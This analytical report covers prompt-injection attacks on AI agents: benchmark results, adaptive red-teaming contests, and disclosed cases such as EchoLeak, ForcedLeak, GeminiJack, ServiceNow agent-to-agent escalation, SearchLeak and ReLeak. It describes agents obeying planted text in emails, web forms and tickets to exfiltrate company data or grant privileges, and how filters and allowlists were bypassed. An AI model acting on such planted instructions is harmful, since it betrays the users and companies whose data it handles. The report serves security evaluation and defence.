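Rashidi suggests that companies could clean only the first tool output, since 67% of the successful attacks were there. But that figure reflects the test's design, because all the tasks were short and the researcher chose where to place the attacks. In an actual office, the attacker may control a document that the agent opens fifth, and an attacker who learned that only the first output was cleaned would have good reason to place the attack in a later one.

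Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, followed none of the planted instructions at any position. It often resisted them, but it also called fewer tools and so read fewer attacks. With only 20 runs at each position, the attacks' true success rate at any one position could still be as high as 16%.

### FrontierBreach

*FrontierBreach*, published in November 2026 by PromptArmor, a company that sells agent security, tests current models on longer and more realistic work. PromptArmor took the tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, and used software to add attacks. In one kind of task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. PromptArmor based the attacks on methods its researchers had found in real systems. The attacks are meant to cause serious harm, including data theft and ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

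PromptArmor ran each case five times at medium effort, a setting that limits how much a model reasons before acting. It used fixed rules to decide whether an attack succeeded, a method it calls "deterministic verification". The table gives the results for ten of the 22 models.

| Model | Developer | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 2.4% | 0.2–4.6% |
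| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4.3% | 1.4–7.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7.6% | 3.8–11.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 10.0% | 5.8–14.2% |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 15.2% | 10.1–20.3% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 31.4% | 24.8–38.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 33.3% | 26.6–40.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 33.3% | 26.6–40.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 50.0% | 42.9–57.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | 91.4% | 87.4–95.4% |

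The 21 models in the original set averaged 34.9%. PromptArmor later added Gemini 4 Carbon. The intervals for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 overlap too much to rank one above the other, but the gap between either of them and Grok 4.5 is far too large to be chance.

Even these intervals may be too narrow. After rounding, every published rate matches a multiple of 1/210, as 42 cases run five times each would produce, and the intervals are about as wide as 210 independent runs would give. But five runs of the same case are not independent, because an attack that succeeds against a model once will probably succeed again. If PromptArmor treated the runs as independent, a new set of cases could easily produce rates outside the published intervals.

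PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, and it advertises higher success rates against leading models than any other benchmark. This gives it a reason to look for attacks that work, so its figures probably overstate how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. That interest explains less about the differences between models, unless PromptArmor refined its attacks more against some models than others.

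Agents have made some progress in these tests. The attack success rate for OpenAI's models fell from 33.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and xAI's fell from 91.4% for Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7. But 7.6% is still about one success in every 13 attempts, which may be enough for an attacker who can send many emails at almost no cost.

### The limits of fixed tests

In a fixed test, researchers choose the tasks and attacks in advance and give every model the same ones, which makes the models easier to compare. For instance, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than Kimi K3 on FrontierBreach, which matters to a company about to switch between them. Developers can also rerun a fixed test after each change to see whether they have brought back an old weakness.

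Scores from different benchmarks are much harder to compare. In June, Dingeto and Leeney (2026) tested eight models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 215 scenarios involving 24 workplace services. Attacks succeeded between 32% and 81% of the time. Two months later, Cohen and Segal (2026) reported in *ENT-IPI Bench*, published through Alice, another AI security company, that every leading model they tested failed most of their 147 office scenarios. FrontierBreach reports much lower attack success rates for the leading models, but it tested newer models on different tasks. The headline figures don't show how much of the difference comes from better models and how much from easier cases.

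A single model's score can vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8% of first attempts succeeded when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. An employer who looks up only one figure for a model may find one measured in a setting unlike the intended job.

A benchmark can also have many test cases but little variety. Dingeto and Leeney argue that older benchmarks mostly reuse the same attack text, so a model that has learned to ignore that text will pass hundreds of cases. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a similar problem in collections of attacks from security testers, where thousands of entries may repeat one idea. Zorz also reports an experiment in which training on more of these attacks made agents easier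 to hijack.

The most serious limit of a fixed test is that it leaves out attacks invented later. PromptArmor says the attacks in earlier benchmarks no longer work on leading models, and the same will happen to FrontierBreach as developers study its cases. A low score on an old test may mean that a model has become generally harder to mislead, or only that its developer has dealt with those particular attacks. People who can revise their attacks as they go provide a harder test. In a three-week contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, participants were still breaking models at a roughly constant rate when it ended.

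## Tests against attackers who adapt

In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the planted text to get past a particular model or defence. In an evaluation published in January 2025, NIST tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from October 2024 that had resisted AgentDojo's attacks better than most. The strongest of those attacks succeeded 11% of the time. NIST and testers from the UK's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest of these succeeded 81% of the time.

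### New attacks on an unchanged model

The testers developed their attacks on a random sample of AgentDojo's office tasks and measured success on office tasks they had set aside. Otherwise, the 81% might have come from an attack that worked only on the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also succeeded in AgentDojo's travel, banking and workplace chat environments without being adjusted for them, so an outsider may need to know little about a company to attack it.

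This version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was much more robust against the old attacks than the version it replaced, but that improvement gave little protection against the new attacks.

NIST also broke down some results by the attacker's goal. Across five goals, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely. The agent often downloaded and ran a malicious program, which can give an attacker control of the user's computer. It was much less likely to complete a longer task that involved emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand. The average counts each of these the same as sending a harmless email to a stranger.

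In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The designers of most of them had reported attack success rates close to zero. The team tuned its attacks to each defence, using automated search and human testers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

### A contest with 1.8 million attempts

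A public contest lets many people adapt their attacks at once. Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute ran one for a month in spring 2025. According to Gray Swan (2025), participants made 1.8 million attempts against agents running on 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. Success rates ranged from 1.47% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in a mode that let it reason before acting, to 6.49% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

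*Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025), a talk about the same contest, gives the success rate as 100%. That figure counts agents that someone broke at least once, whereas the lower figures count individual attempts, of which about one in 29 succeeded. Almost any agent will be broken at least once if enough people try for long enough, so the 100% figure can't help a company choose between models.

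In some of the contest's tasks, participants attacked the agent directly through the chat, and in others they planted text in a tool output. The totals combine both kinds of attack, so they don't measure how well the agents resisted outsiders.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, whose results appeared in March 2026, covered only attacks by outsiders. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios, including the urgent email described earlier. The agent used tools such as mail or shopping software in 18 scenarios, worked on code in 15, and operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard in the other eight.

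Dziemian and colleagues wrote the start of each conversation, including the user's request and the agent's first tool calls. They left one gap for the contestant's text, such as in the body of an email or a comment in a code file. The agent then took a single turn, in which it could call several tools. Contestants could read the agent's response and revise their text as often as they liked before submitting it for judging.

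An attack counted as successful if it caused a specified harmful action and the agent's final reply showed no sign of it. A program checked for the action, and a language model scored the reply. In seven scenarios, only the program judged the result, so an attack could count as successful even if the reply revealed it.

The rule makes the models look safer than they would in a test that counted every harmful action. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about 53% of those cases, so its overall rate was 8.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had an overall rate of 0.5%, but its reply passed in 23.7% of the cases where it took the action, so it must have taken the action in about 2% of attempts. An attack that hides an unread email works only if the user doesn't notice, but sending a company's files to a stranger does harm even if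 the final reply mentions it.

The success rate also depends on the denominator. After removing exact duplicates, Dziemian and colleagues counted 271,588 attempts. Contestants submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The researchers divide by all attempts, including drafts that contestants could see had failed. Their published rates also leave out four scenarios from a trial round.

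Every model failed some of the time. Opus 4.5 did best, followed by two smaller Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 1.0% and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 1.3%. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had a rate of 4.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst. The contest concealed the models' names, and most models faced between 130 and 160 people, so these differences are unlikely to come from contestants concentrating on a few models.

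More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on a test of difficult science questions, yet attacks succeeded almost twice as often against Gemini. Across all models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak (−0.31) and could easily have arisen by chance. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

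The share of attack attempts that succeeded also varied by setting. It was 4.82% for agents with ordinary tools, 3.13% for agents that operated a computer and 2.51% for coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially vulnerable when operating a computer, with a rate of 16.2%. Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from transcripts of real coding sessions, and suggest that these were closer to what the models had seen in safety training. If so, the partly invented material in the other scenarios may have made agents look more vulnerable than they would be in a real office.

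### Why the successes kept coming

*Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), written for Gray Swan, reports that successes kept pace with attempts, with "no sign of a plateau". If contestants had been using up a small stock of weaknesses, successes should have become rarer as the contest went on.

But a contestant could keep scoring with variations on an attack that already worked, because the researchers removed only exact duplicates. One person's 63 nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. For several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, successes rose faster for a while between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because contestants were reusing an effective approach. The steady total is therefore good evidence that the models stayed vulnerable to continued attacks, but much weaker evidence that people kept discovering new kinds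 of attack.

### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the contest, Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all 13 models. An attack that had beaten a robust model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. The selection included 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5, and between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. Of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an openly available model from Alibaba, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Sonnet 4.5.

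Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that work on robust models exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. The transfer results alone don't establish this, because they also fit a simpler explanation. If attacks vary in strength and models vary in resistance, an attack strong enough to beat the most resistant model should beat most of the others, whatever weakness it uses.

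Either way, an attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses can prepare by practising on a robust one. But against some models, more than half of those 44 attacks failed, so Dziemian overstates the result in summarising that someone who breaks the most robust model can probably break everything. An attack didn't always work a second time even on the model it had originally worked on.

The rerun included Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the contest. Attacks succeeded against it 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of this improvement may be real, but contestants had written some of the attacks specifically for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

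### How the contest differed from a real attack

The organisers let contestants read the conversation they were attacking and asked developers to switch off extra filters that normally protect some of these models.

Ten of the 13 models ran without thinking, the written reasoning that many models can produce before they act. Thinking may help. When the researchers reran the attacks on Kimi K2, 30% succeeded with thinking and 35% without. But it is not enough, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had thinking switched on and was still the most vulnerable model in the contest.

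Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are within a single turn. Most of the contest's conditions favoured the attacker, but contestants had only three weeks and could place text in only one source. A real attacker may have months and may be able to build up an attack over several messages.

### Adding up repeated attempts

A success rate of 0.5% sounds small, but an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are also independent, all *n* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

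*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

At Opus 4.5's rate of *p* = 0.005, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. With 1,000 attempts, the chance is about 99.3%.

The formula is not a forecast, because it assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that earlier failures reveal nothing about later ones. In practice, a model that ignores one version of an attack will probably ignore a slightly reworded version too. An attacker who learns from failures, however, may do better than the formula predicts, because their later attempts are stronger.

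The contest's results show that an attack's chance of success varied between scenarios. Contestants made about 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5 and succeeded about 60 times. If they had spread their attempts evenly over 37 equally difficult scenarios, about seven would have stayed unbroken by chance. Instead, 24 stayed unbroken, and all the successes came from the other 13.

If, in the extreme case, those 24 scenarios were unbreakable and the other 13 were all equally difficult, each attempt on one of the 13 would have about a 1.4% chance of success. An attacker facing one scenario chosen at random would have about a 27% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and about a 35% chance within 1,000. Further attempts would add nothing, because the attacker would either have succeeded or be facing an unbreakable scenario.

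The formula is just as poor at predicting the results of tests in which researchers measured repeated attempts directly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for a set of particularly strong attacks.

| Attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 | Measured success | Formula with *p* = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% |

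The formula's estimate is roughly right for ten attempts but far too high for 100. NIST had a similar result in 2025. When its staff repeated each of the five attacks 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, all 25 would have failed less than once in a billion runs.

The contest's 0.5% success rate also shouldn't be applied to everything an agent reads, because it measures deliberate attacks by people who could see the conversation. Dziemian argues that the rate is dangerous because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but most emails aren't attacks. In the public challenge to Fernando Irarrázaval's email assistant, attackers couldn't see the conversation. A 0.5% rate would have produced about 30 successes in their 6,000 attempts. There were none, although that assistant used a slightly newer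 model, Opus 4.6.

### Results in developers' system cards

The most detailed recent results on prompt injection are in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a September 2026 document that describes how the company tested the model. One test uses 1,804 attacks that Gray Swan selected from its contests because they worked on many models. Against Fable 5.1, an attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with 15. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2% of the time against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others.

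These comparisons need some care. The Claude models ran with classifiers that detect requests about hacking or dangerous biology and pass them to an older Claude model. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, with whatever safeguards those services included. Anthropic left out models that contestants had attacked directly, because models tend to do worse on attacks written for them.

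A test can also become harder over time. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reported that attacks on it had a success rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts. The September card gives 4.8% for the same model. By then Anthropic's results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, which probably explains most of the increase. Comparing Opus 5's original figure with a competitor's later one would have meant comparing results from different versions of the test.

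Besides fixed attacks, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trains Shade against older Claude models in 40 scenarios, then runs it against new models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Shade is therefore adapted to the scenarios but not to the newest model. In 2026 Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. Its success rate against Opus 5 with thinking was 90.93%, compared with 2.68% for the earlier version.

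As in NIST's evaluation, the attacker had improved while the model stayed the same. Anthropic considers the stronger test "highly permissive" and unlike the attacks it expects in practice, because real attackers usually can't rehearse on their target's exact task. The 90.93% rate was also measured without the detectors that Anthropic's products use to inspect tool outputs. With the detectors on, the rate fell to 18.21%, but Shade still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios.

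Other developers have published less than Anthropic. VentureBeat compared documents from spring 2026 and found that the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave injection results for four settings. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score, for known attacks on connectors, and Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. Only Anthropic showed how attack success rates changed with repeated attempts.

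All of these models have successors. FrontierBreach compares Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 using fixed attacks, so it doesn't measure how well they withstand an attacker who adapts to them.

### Why rankings change from test to test

The Arena's results differed sharply between models. CAISI, the NIST centre that ran the 2025 evaluation, helped to analyse the data, and its *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such comparisons can help people choose a model for an agent. That advice is reasonable only if a model that does well in one test also does well in others, and Anthropic's tests of its own models suggest that this often isn't true. The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded, with thinking on and the injection detectors off.

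| Test | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5 | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier version of Shade | 9.26% | 9.70% | 2.68% | 0.3% |
| Coding, stronger version of Shade | 56.87% | 86.87% | 90.93% | 19.47% |
| Operating a computer, Shade | 0.07% | 2.50% | 0.18% | 2.25% |
| Using a web browser, attacks found on an older model | 2.64% | 6.04% | 2.09% | 0.28% |

Opus 5 ranked second against the earlier coding attacker and last against the stronger one. Sonnet 5, a smaller model than Opus 5, did best in three tests but was well behind Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 in the computer-use test. In the Arena, by contrast, the larger Claude models had been more robust.

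Part of the explanation is that some figures are for a different model from the one named at the top of the column. Against the earlier coding attacker, the hacking classifier sent 95% of Fable 5.1's requests to Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on a response from that older model. None of Sonnet 5's requests went to another model. The 9.26% figure is still relevant to customers, whose requests would be redirected in the same way, but readers can learn little from it about Fable 5.1 itself.

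Against the stronger attacker, Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests directly and no attack succeeded. This doesn't show that the model would have resisted the attacks without the classifier, because the classifier decided which requests the model answered and may have diverted the attacks most likely to work.

How models rank also depends on where the attacks came from. Anthropic's browser test used attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.7, so it favours models that no longer share its weaknesses. An attacker who started with Sonnet 5 might find attacks that reverse the ranking. The Arena partly avoided this problem by letting people attack all the models at once.

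Settings can also change the order, and testers sometimes get them wrong. Gray Swan found that some earlier tests of Claude models labelled "without thinking" had run with thinking on. With the settings corrected, thinking cut Sonnet 5's rate against the stronger coding attacker from 40.30% to 19.47%. Against the earlier attacker, the rate was slightly higher with thinking.

Finally, how the two models compare depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Against the stronger coding attacker, single attempts succeeded 19.47% of the time on Sonnet 5 and 90.93% of the time on Opus 5. With 200 attempts at each of the 40 scenarios, Shade broke Sonnet 5 in 36 and Opus 5 in all 40. The choice of model would therefore matter much more to a company that could detect and block an attacker after the first failure than to one that let strangers keep sending its agent messages.

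## Case reports: assistants that read company email and documents

The tests described so far took place in invented offices. Security researchers also attack the assistants that companies buy, usually in test accounts. They report what they find to the maker and give it time to fix the fault before publishing. The cases below, which involve products from Microsoft, Salesforce, Google and ServiceNow, came to light before any known criminal use.

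### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. When an employee asks about a project, software searches that person's mailbox, files and Teams chats and the company's internal sites, then adds whatever looks relevant to the model's context window. Although only employees can use Copilot, anyone can email them. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, told Microsoft that a single email from outside could make Copilot disclose company data. They named the weakness EchoLeak.

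The finders' own account, by Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes an attack in three stages:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that contains planted instructions. The employee doesn't have to open it.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and the search brings the email into the context together with internal material.
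3. The model follows the planted instructions and writes a reply that includes an image. As in the earlier chatbot leaks that Willison listed, the image's address carries private data to the attacker when the browser tries to load it.

Copilot could not send email by itself, so the attack relied on how the browser displayed Copilot's reply. In *EchoLeak*, a university case study, Reddy and Gujral (2025) note that the employee would have seen only what looked like a broken link or image.

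Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to click on anything the attacker sent. But the victim does have to ask Copilot something that makes its search retrieve the attacker's email. Ravia reports that the team found a way to make the email turn up for questions on various topics, but gives no figure for how often this worked. The attacker could obtain only what was in the model's context, such as the chat history and the documents Copilot had just fetched. That could include very sensitive material, but it is much less than everything the employee has permission to open.

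Microsoft began fixing the problem in the spring and finished in May 2025. The changes were on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim Security published its findings on 11 June. It told SC Media (*Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*) that the weakness had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack.

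### Why four safeguards did not stop it

Copilot already had protections against this kind of theft, including a classifier that scanned incoming text and tried to block injections before they reached the model. Ravia attributes the classifier's failure partly to a shortage of realistic training examples. The planted email was also hard to detect because it resembled ordinary office correspondence, which is full of instructions to its human readers. A classifier that blocked every email containing instructions would block much of a company's mail.

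Another safeguard removed links to outside websites from Copilot's replies, but it recognised fewer ways of writing a link than the software that displayed the replies.

The page that showed Copilot's replies also loaded images only from an approved list of sites, many of them Microsoft's own. But one approved service could fetch content from other addresses on request, so the browser sent the data to that service, which passed it on to the attacker. If the list had blocked this, the attacker could still have used a weaker version of the attack that required the employee to click a link.

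Finally, Copilot normally cites the sources for its answers, which might have led the employee to the strange email. The planted instructions prevented this too. Copilot's model influenced which sources the reply cited, so this safeguard depended on a model that was already following the attacker's instructions.

Copilot's link filter and approved list both failed for reasons that web developers knew about long before language models, and such faults have definite fixes. The NCSC's advice to limit the damage from a misled model with ordinary software is still sound, but it works only if that software has no security flaws of its own.

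Aim Security, which found the flaw, gives conflicting accounts of whether customers could have prevented the attack. Ravia writes that, as far as the team knew, no administrator setting would have stopped it. Aim Security's *EchoLeak*, a page of questions and answers, says that companies can configure Copilot to ignore external emails. That setting may not have existed when the team found the flaw, since Reddy and Gujral say that Microsoft reportedly added options of this kind with its fixes. If a company uses the setting, Copilot can't base its answers on emails from customers and suppliers.

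EchoLeak's novelty is also debatable. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025), a short post that shares its title with the finders' report, calls it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Ravia's narrower claim is that in the earlier attacks, the user had to direct the chatbot to the hostile material, or the attacker could extract only very limited data. EchoLeak had neither restriction, and it affected a product that companies had connected to their internal files.

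### A public web form and a shared document

Attackers can also reach an agent through a form on a company's website. Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer relations, has a feature called Web-to-Lead that turns the forms potential customers fill in into sales records. Its Agentforce agents can then work on those records. Noma Security, another seller of AI protection, found that a stranger could put instructions in the form. Apostol (2025) explains in *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* that the instructions had no effect until an employee used the agent on that record. The agent could then disclose other information from the customer database.

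Noma called this ForcedLeak. Noma reported it on 28 July 2025, Salesforce fixed it on 8 September and the details became public on 25 September, according to *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025), a notice from ThaiCERT, Thailand's national cybersecurity response team. Only companies that had switched on Web-to-Lead were at risk.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* reports that, to fix the vulnerability, Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses and took back control of an expired domain that attackers could have used. Anyone can register an expired domain, and if a company's software still trusts it, the new owner receives whatever the software sends there.

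Salesforce says its patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to a statement published by Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. The agent may still follow instructions in web forms, though ThaiCERT lists its excessive willingness to do so among the causes. The patches therefore might not stop an attacker who wants to corrupt a sales record rather than steal data.

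Noma found a similar weakness, GeminiJack, in two Google products that search a company's documents, Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search. The outside text could arrive in an email, a calendar invitation or a shared document, and an employee's routine search triggered the attack. The attacker could then obtain emails, calendar entries and documents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that Noma told Google about the weakness in June 2025, on the day it was discovered. Google had fixed it by November, according to SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise*. Noma called GeminiJack an "architectural weakness" and said Google changed how the two products work with the systems that index and retrieve documents, and fully separated Vertex AI Search from Gemini Enterprise.

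### Instructions passed between ServiceNow agents

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to handle IT problems and other internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can read a ticket, categorise it and update records. If an agent can't finish a task, it can look for another to help. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, a company that protects business software, tested what this ability to recruit other agents could lead to when a ticket contained instructions.

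According to AppOmni, Costello created a user who could open tickets but could not read anyone else's, and planted text in one of that user's tickets. An administrator then asked an agent to categorise the ticket. That agent called on a more powerful one, which copied the contents of a restricted ticket into that user's ticket, where the user could read them.

The agents had the privileges of the administrator who started the task, which were far greater than those of the person who wrote the planted text. Hardy's compiler overwrote the billing file for the same reason. The NCSC repeats the rule that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. This rule would have prevented the theft, because the person who wrote the ticket had no right to open the restricted record.

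In this test the data never left ServiceNow, so a list of trusted web addresses would not have stopped the attack. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and, where the system could send email, to email records outside the company. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on during the tests.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello partly agreed, telling The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery "isn't a bug in the AI" and came from certain default settings. By default, ServiceNow puts agents that share a chat channel into one team and lets them find each other. A customer can split them into separate teams or require a person to approve each sensitive action. AppOmni says the attack works only if the agents' tools run without such approval.

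Each ServiceNow customer has to fix this themselves, whereas Microsoft protected every Copilot user from EchoLeak at once by changing its servers in May 2025. A ServiceNow customer who hasn't reviewed the settings may still have agents that an attacker could use in this way.

### Copilot again in 2026

Two groups of researchers found new ways to get data out of Copilot in 2026. *SearchLeak* (2026), published in June by the data security company Varonis, describes an attack through the search page of Copilot's enterprise version. The attacker sends an employee a link to a genuine Microsoft address, with a request included in the link. If the employee clicks it, Copilot treats the request as if the employee had typed it and searches with the employee's full permissions.

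In Varonis' demonstration, Copilot put the subject line of an email into the address of an image. Subject lines sometimes contain login codes. Copilot's safeguard turned such images into harmless text only when the reply was complete, and by then the browser had already requested the image. As with EchoLeak, an approved Microsoft service passed the data on.

In SearchLeak, unlike the other cases, the attacker's text reached the model as the user's own request rather than in an email or document that the assistant had fetched. A model trained on OpenAI's instruction hierarchy would rank such a request above any tool output, so better training of that kind would not have helped. The fault was in the web page, which submitted a request that the employee had never written.

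In December 2026 the team behind EchoLeak, now part of the network security company Cato Networks, disclosed three more attacks on Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel one year on. Again an outsider only had to send an email, which could stay unread until the employee asked Copilot for something. The attacks sent data out in an image address, through a link to a saved file, or by means of program code. *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports that the program code got data out of an enclosed environment that was documented as blocking outgoing traffic. Microsoft fixed the three routes on 17 September, 11 November and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks.

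Some of the coverage made the researchers' demonstrations sound like real attacks. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims", although Microsoft had already fixed the faults.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the team that found ReLeak as saying that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. ReLeak shows that closing EchoLeak's route left others open. It is weaker evidence about progress, because a published attack doesn't show how many attempts failed first. If finding a working attack took the team a week in 2025 and six months in 2026, Copilot would have become much safer, but the reports would look about the same.

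### What the cases have in common

| Case | Where outside text entered | Access the attacker borrowed | What the employee did | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | The employee's mail, files and chats | Asked a work question | Fixed by May 2025 |
| ForcedLeak, Salesforce Agentforce | Public web form | The agent's access to customer records | Used the agent on the new record | Fixed in September 2025 |
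| GeminiJack, Google Gemini Enterprise | Email, invitation or shared document | The assistant's access to mail, calendars and documents | Ran a routine search | Fixed by November 2025 |
| ServiceNow Now Assist | Ticket | An administrator's privileges | Had a ticket categorised | Called it intended and clarified the documentation |
| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Link with a built-in request | Everything the employee could search | Clicked the link | Fixed by June 2026 |
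| ReLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot | Email | The employee's mail, files and chats | Made an ordinary request | Fixed from September to November 2026 |

In most of these cases the attacker used a channel the company keeps open on purpose. Except for SearchLeak, the attacks began when an employee used the assistant as intended, so training staff to avoid suspicious links would have done little to prevent them.

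The attacks sent data out through useful features. Images make replies easier to read, and agents that can call on each other get more done. Salesforce fixed ForcedLeak by closing a route out, which removes one part of Willison's lethal trifecta. But an office assistant has many such routes, and a maker who closes them one at a time has to find each before an attacker does. A model that still follows planted instructions can leak data through any route left open. That is probably why researchers kept finding leaks in Copilot after Microsoft had fixed EchoLeak.

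Salesforce took six weeks to fix ForcedLeak, Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, and Google took up to five months to fix GeminiJack. Customers were exposed during that time without knowing it, although disclosing the flaws sooner would also have alerted attackers.

### What a severity score measures

Scores such as EchoLeak's 9.3 come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, a standard that rates weaknesses from 0 to 10. The score depends on how much damage a successful attack would do and what the attacker needs, such as an account or a click from the victim, but not on how likely an attack is.

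The standard leaves room for judgement. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that ForcedLeak's score rose from 9.1 to 9.4. SearchLeak has two scores, both reported in Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*. Microsoft gave it 6.5, a medium rating, because the victim had to click a link, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, a high rating, on the basis that the victim had to do nothing. The lower score fits the attack better, since Varonis describes a click. Microsoft also labelled SearchLeak "critical" on its own separate scale, according to The Next Web, so a headline could accurately call it medium, high or critical.

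These scores also don't show how often an attack works, which matters more for language models than for most software. A conventional flaw can often be exploited every time once the conditions are right, but a model may follow planted text on one occasion and ignore it on the next. Version 3.1 of the standard, which Microsoft used for SearchLeak, rates the difficulty of an attack only as low or high, so an attack that works nine times in ten could have the same score as one that works once in fifty.

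### How far a case report can be trusted

A case report is good evidence that an attack worked at least once, in the finder's setup and on the version of the product available at the time. It also shows that the weakness existed in a product on sale, with the maker's safeguards in place, which benchmarks can't show. When the maker issues a fix, as Microsoft and Salesforce did, that adds some confirmation, because the maker has no interest in exaggerating the problem.

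These reports don't show how common such weaknesses are. Researchers seldom publish failed attacks, and they concentrate on well-known products, where a discovery attracts more attention. The three Copilot cases in the table may mean that Copilot is less secure than its competitors, or only that more people have been trying to break it.

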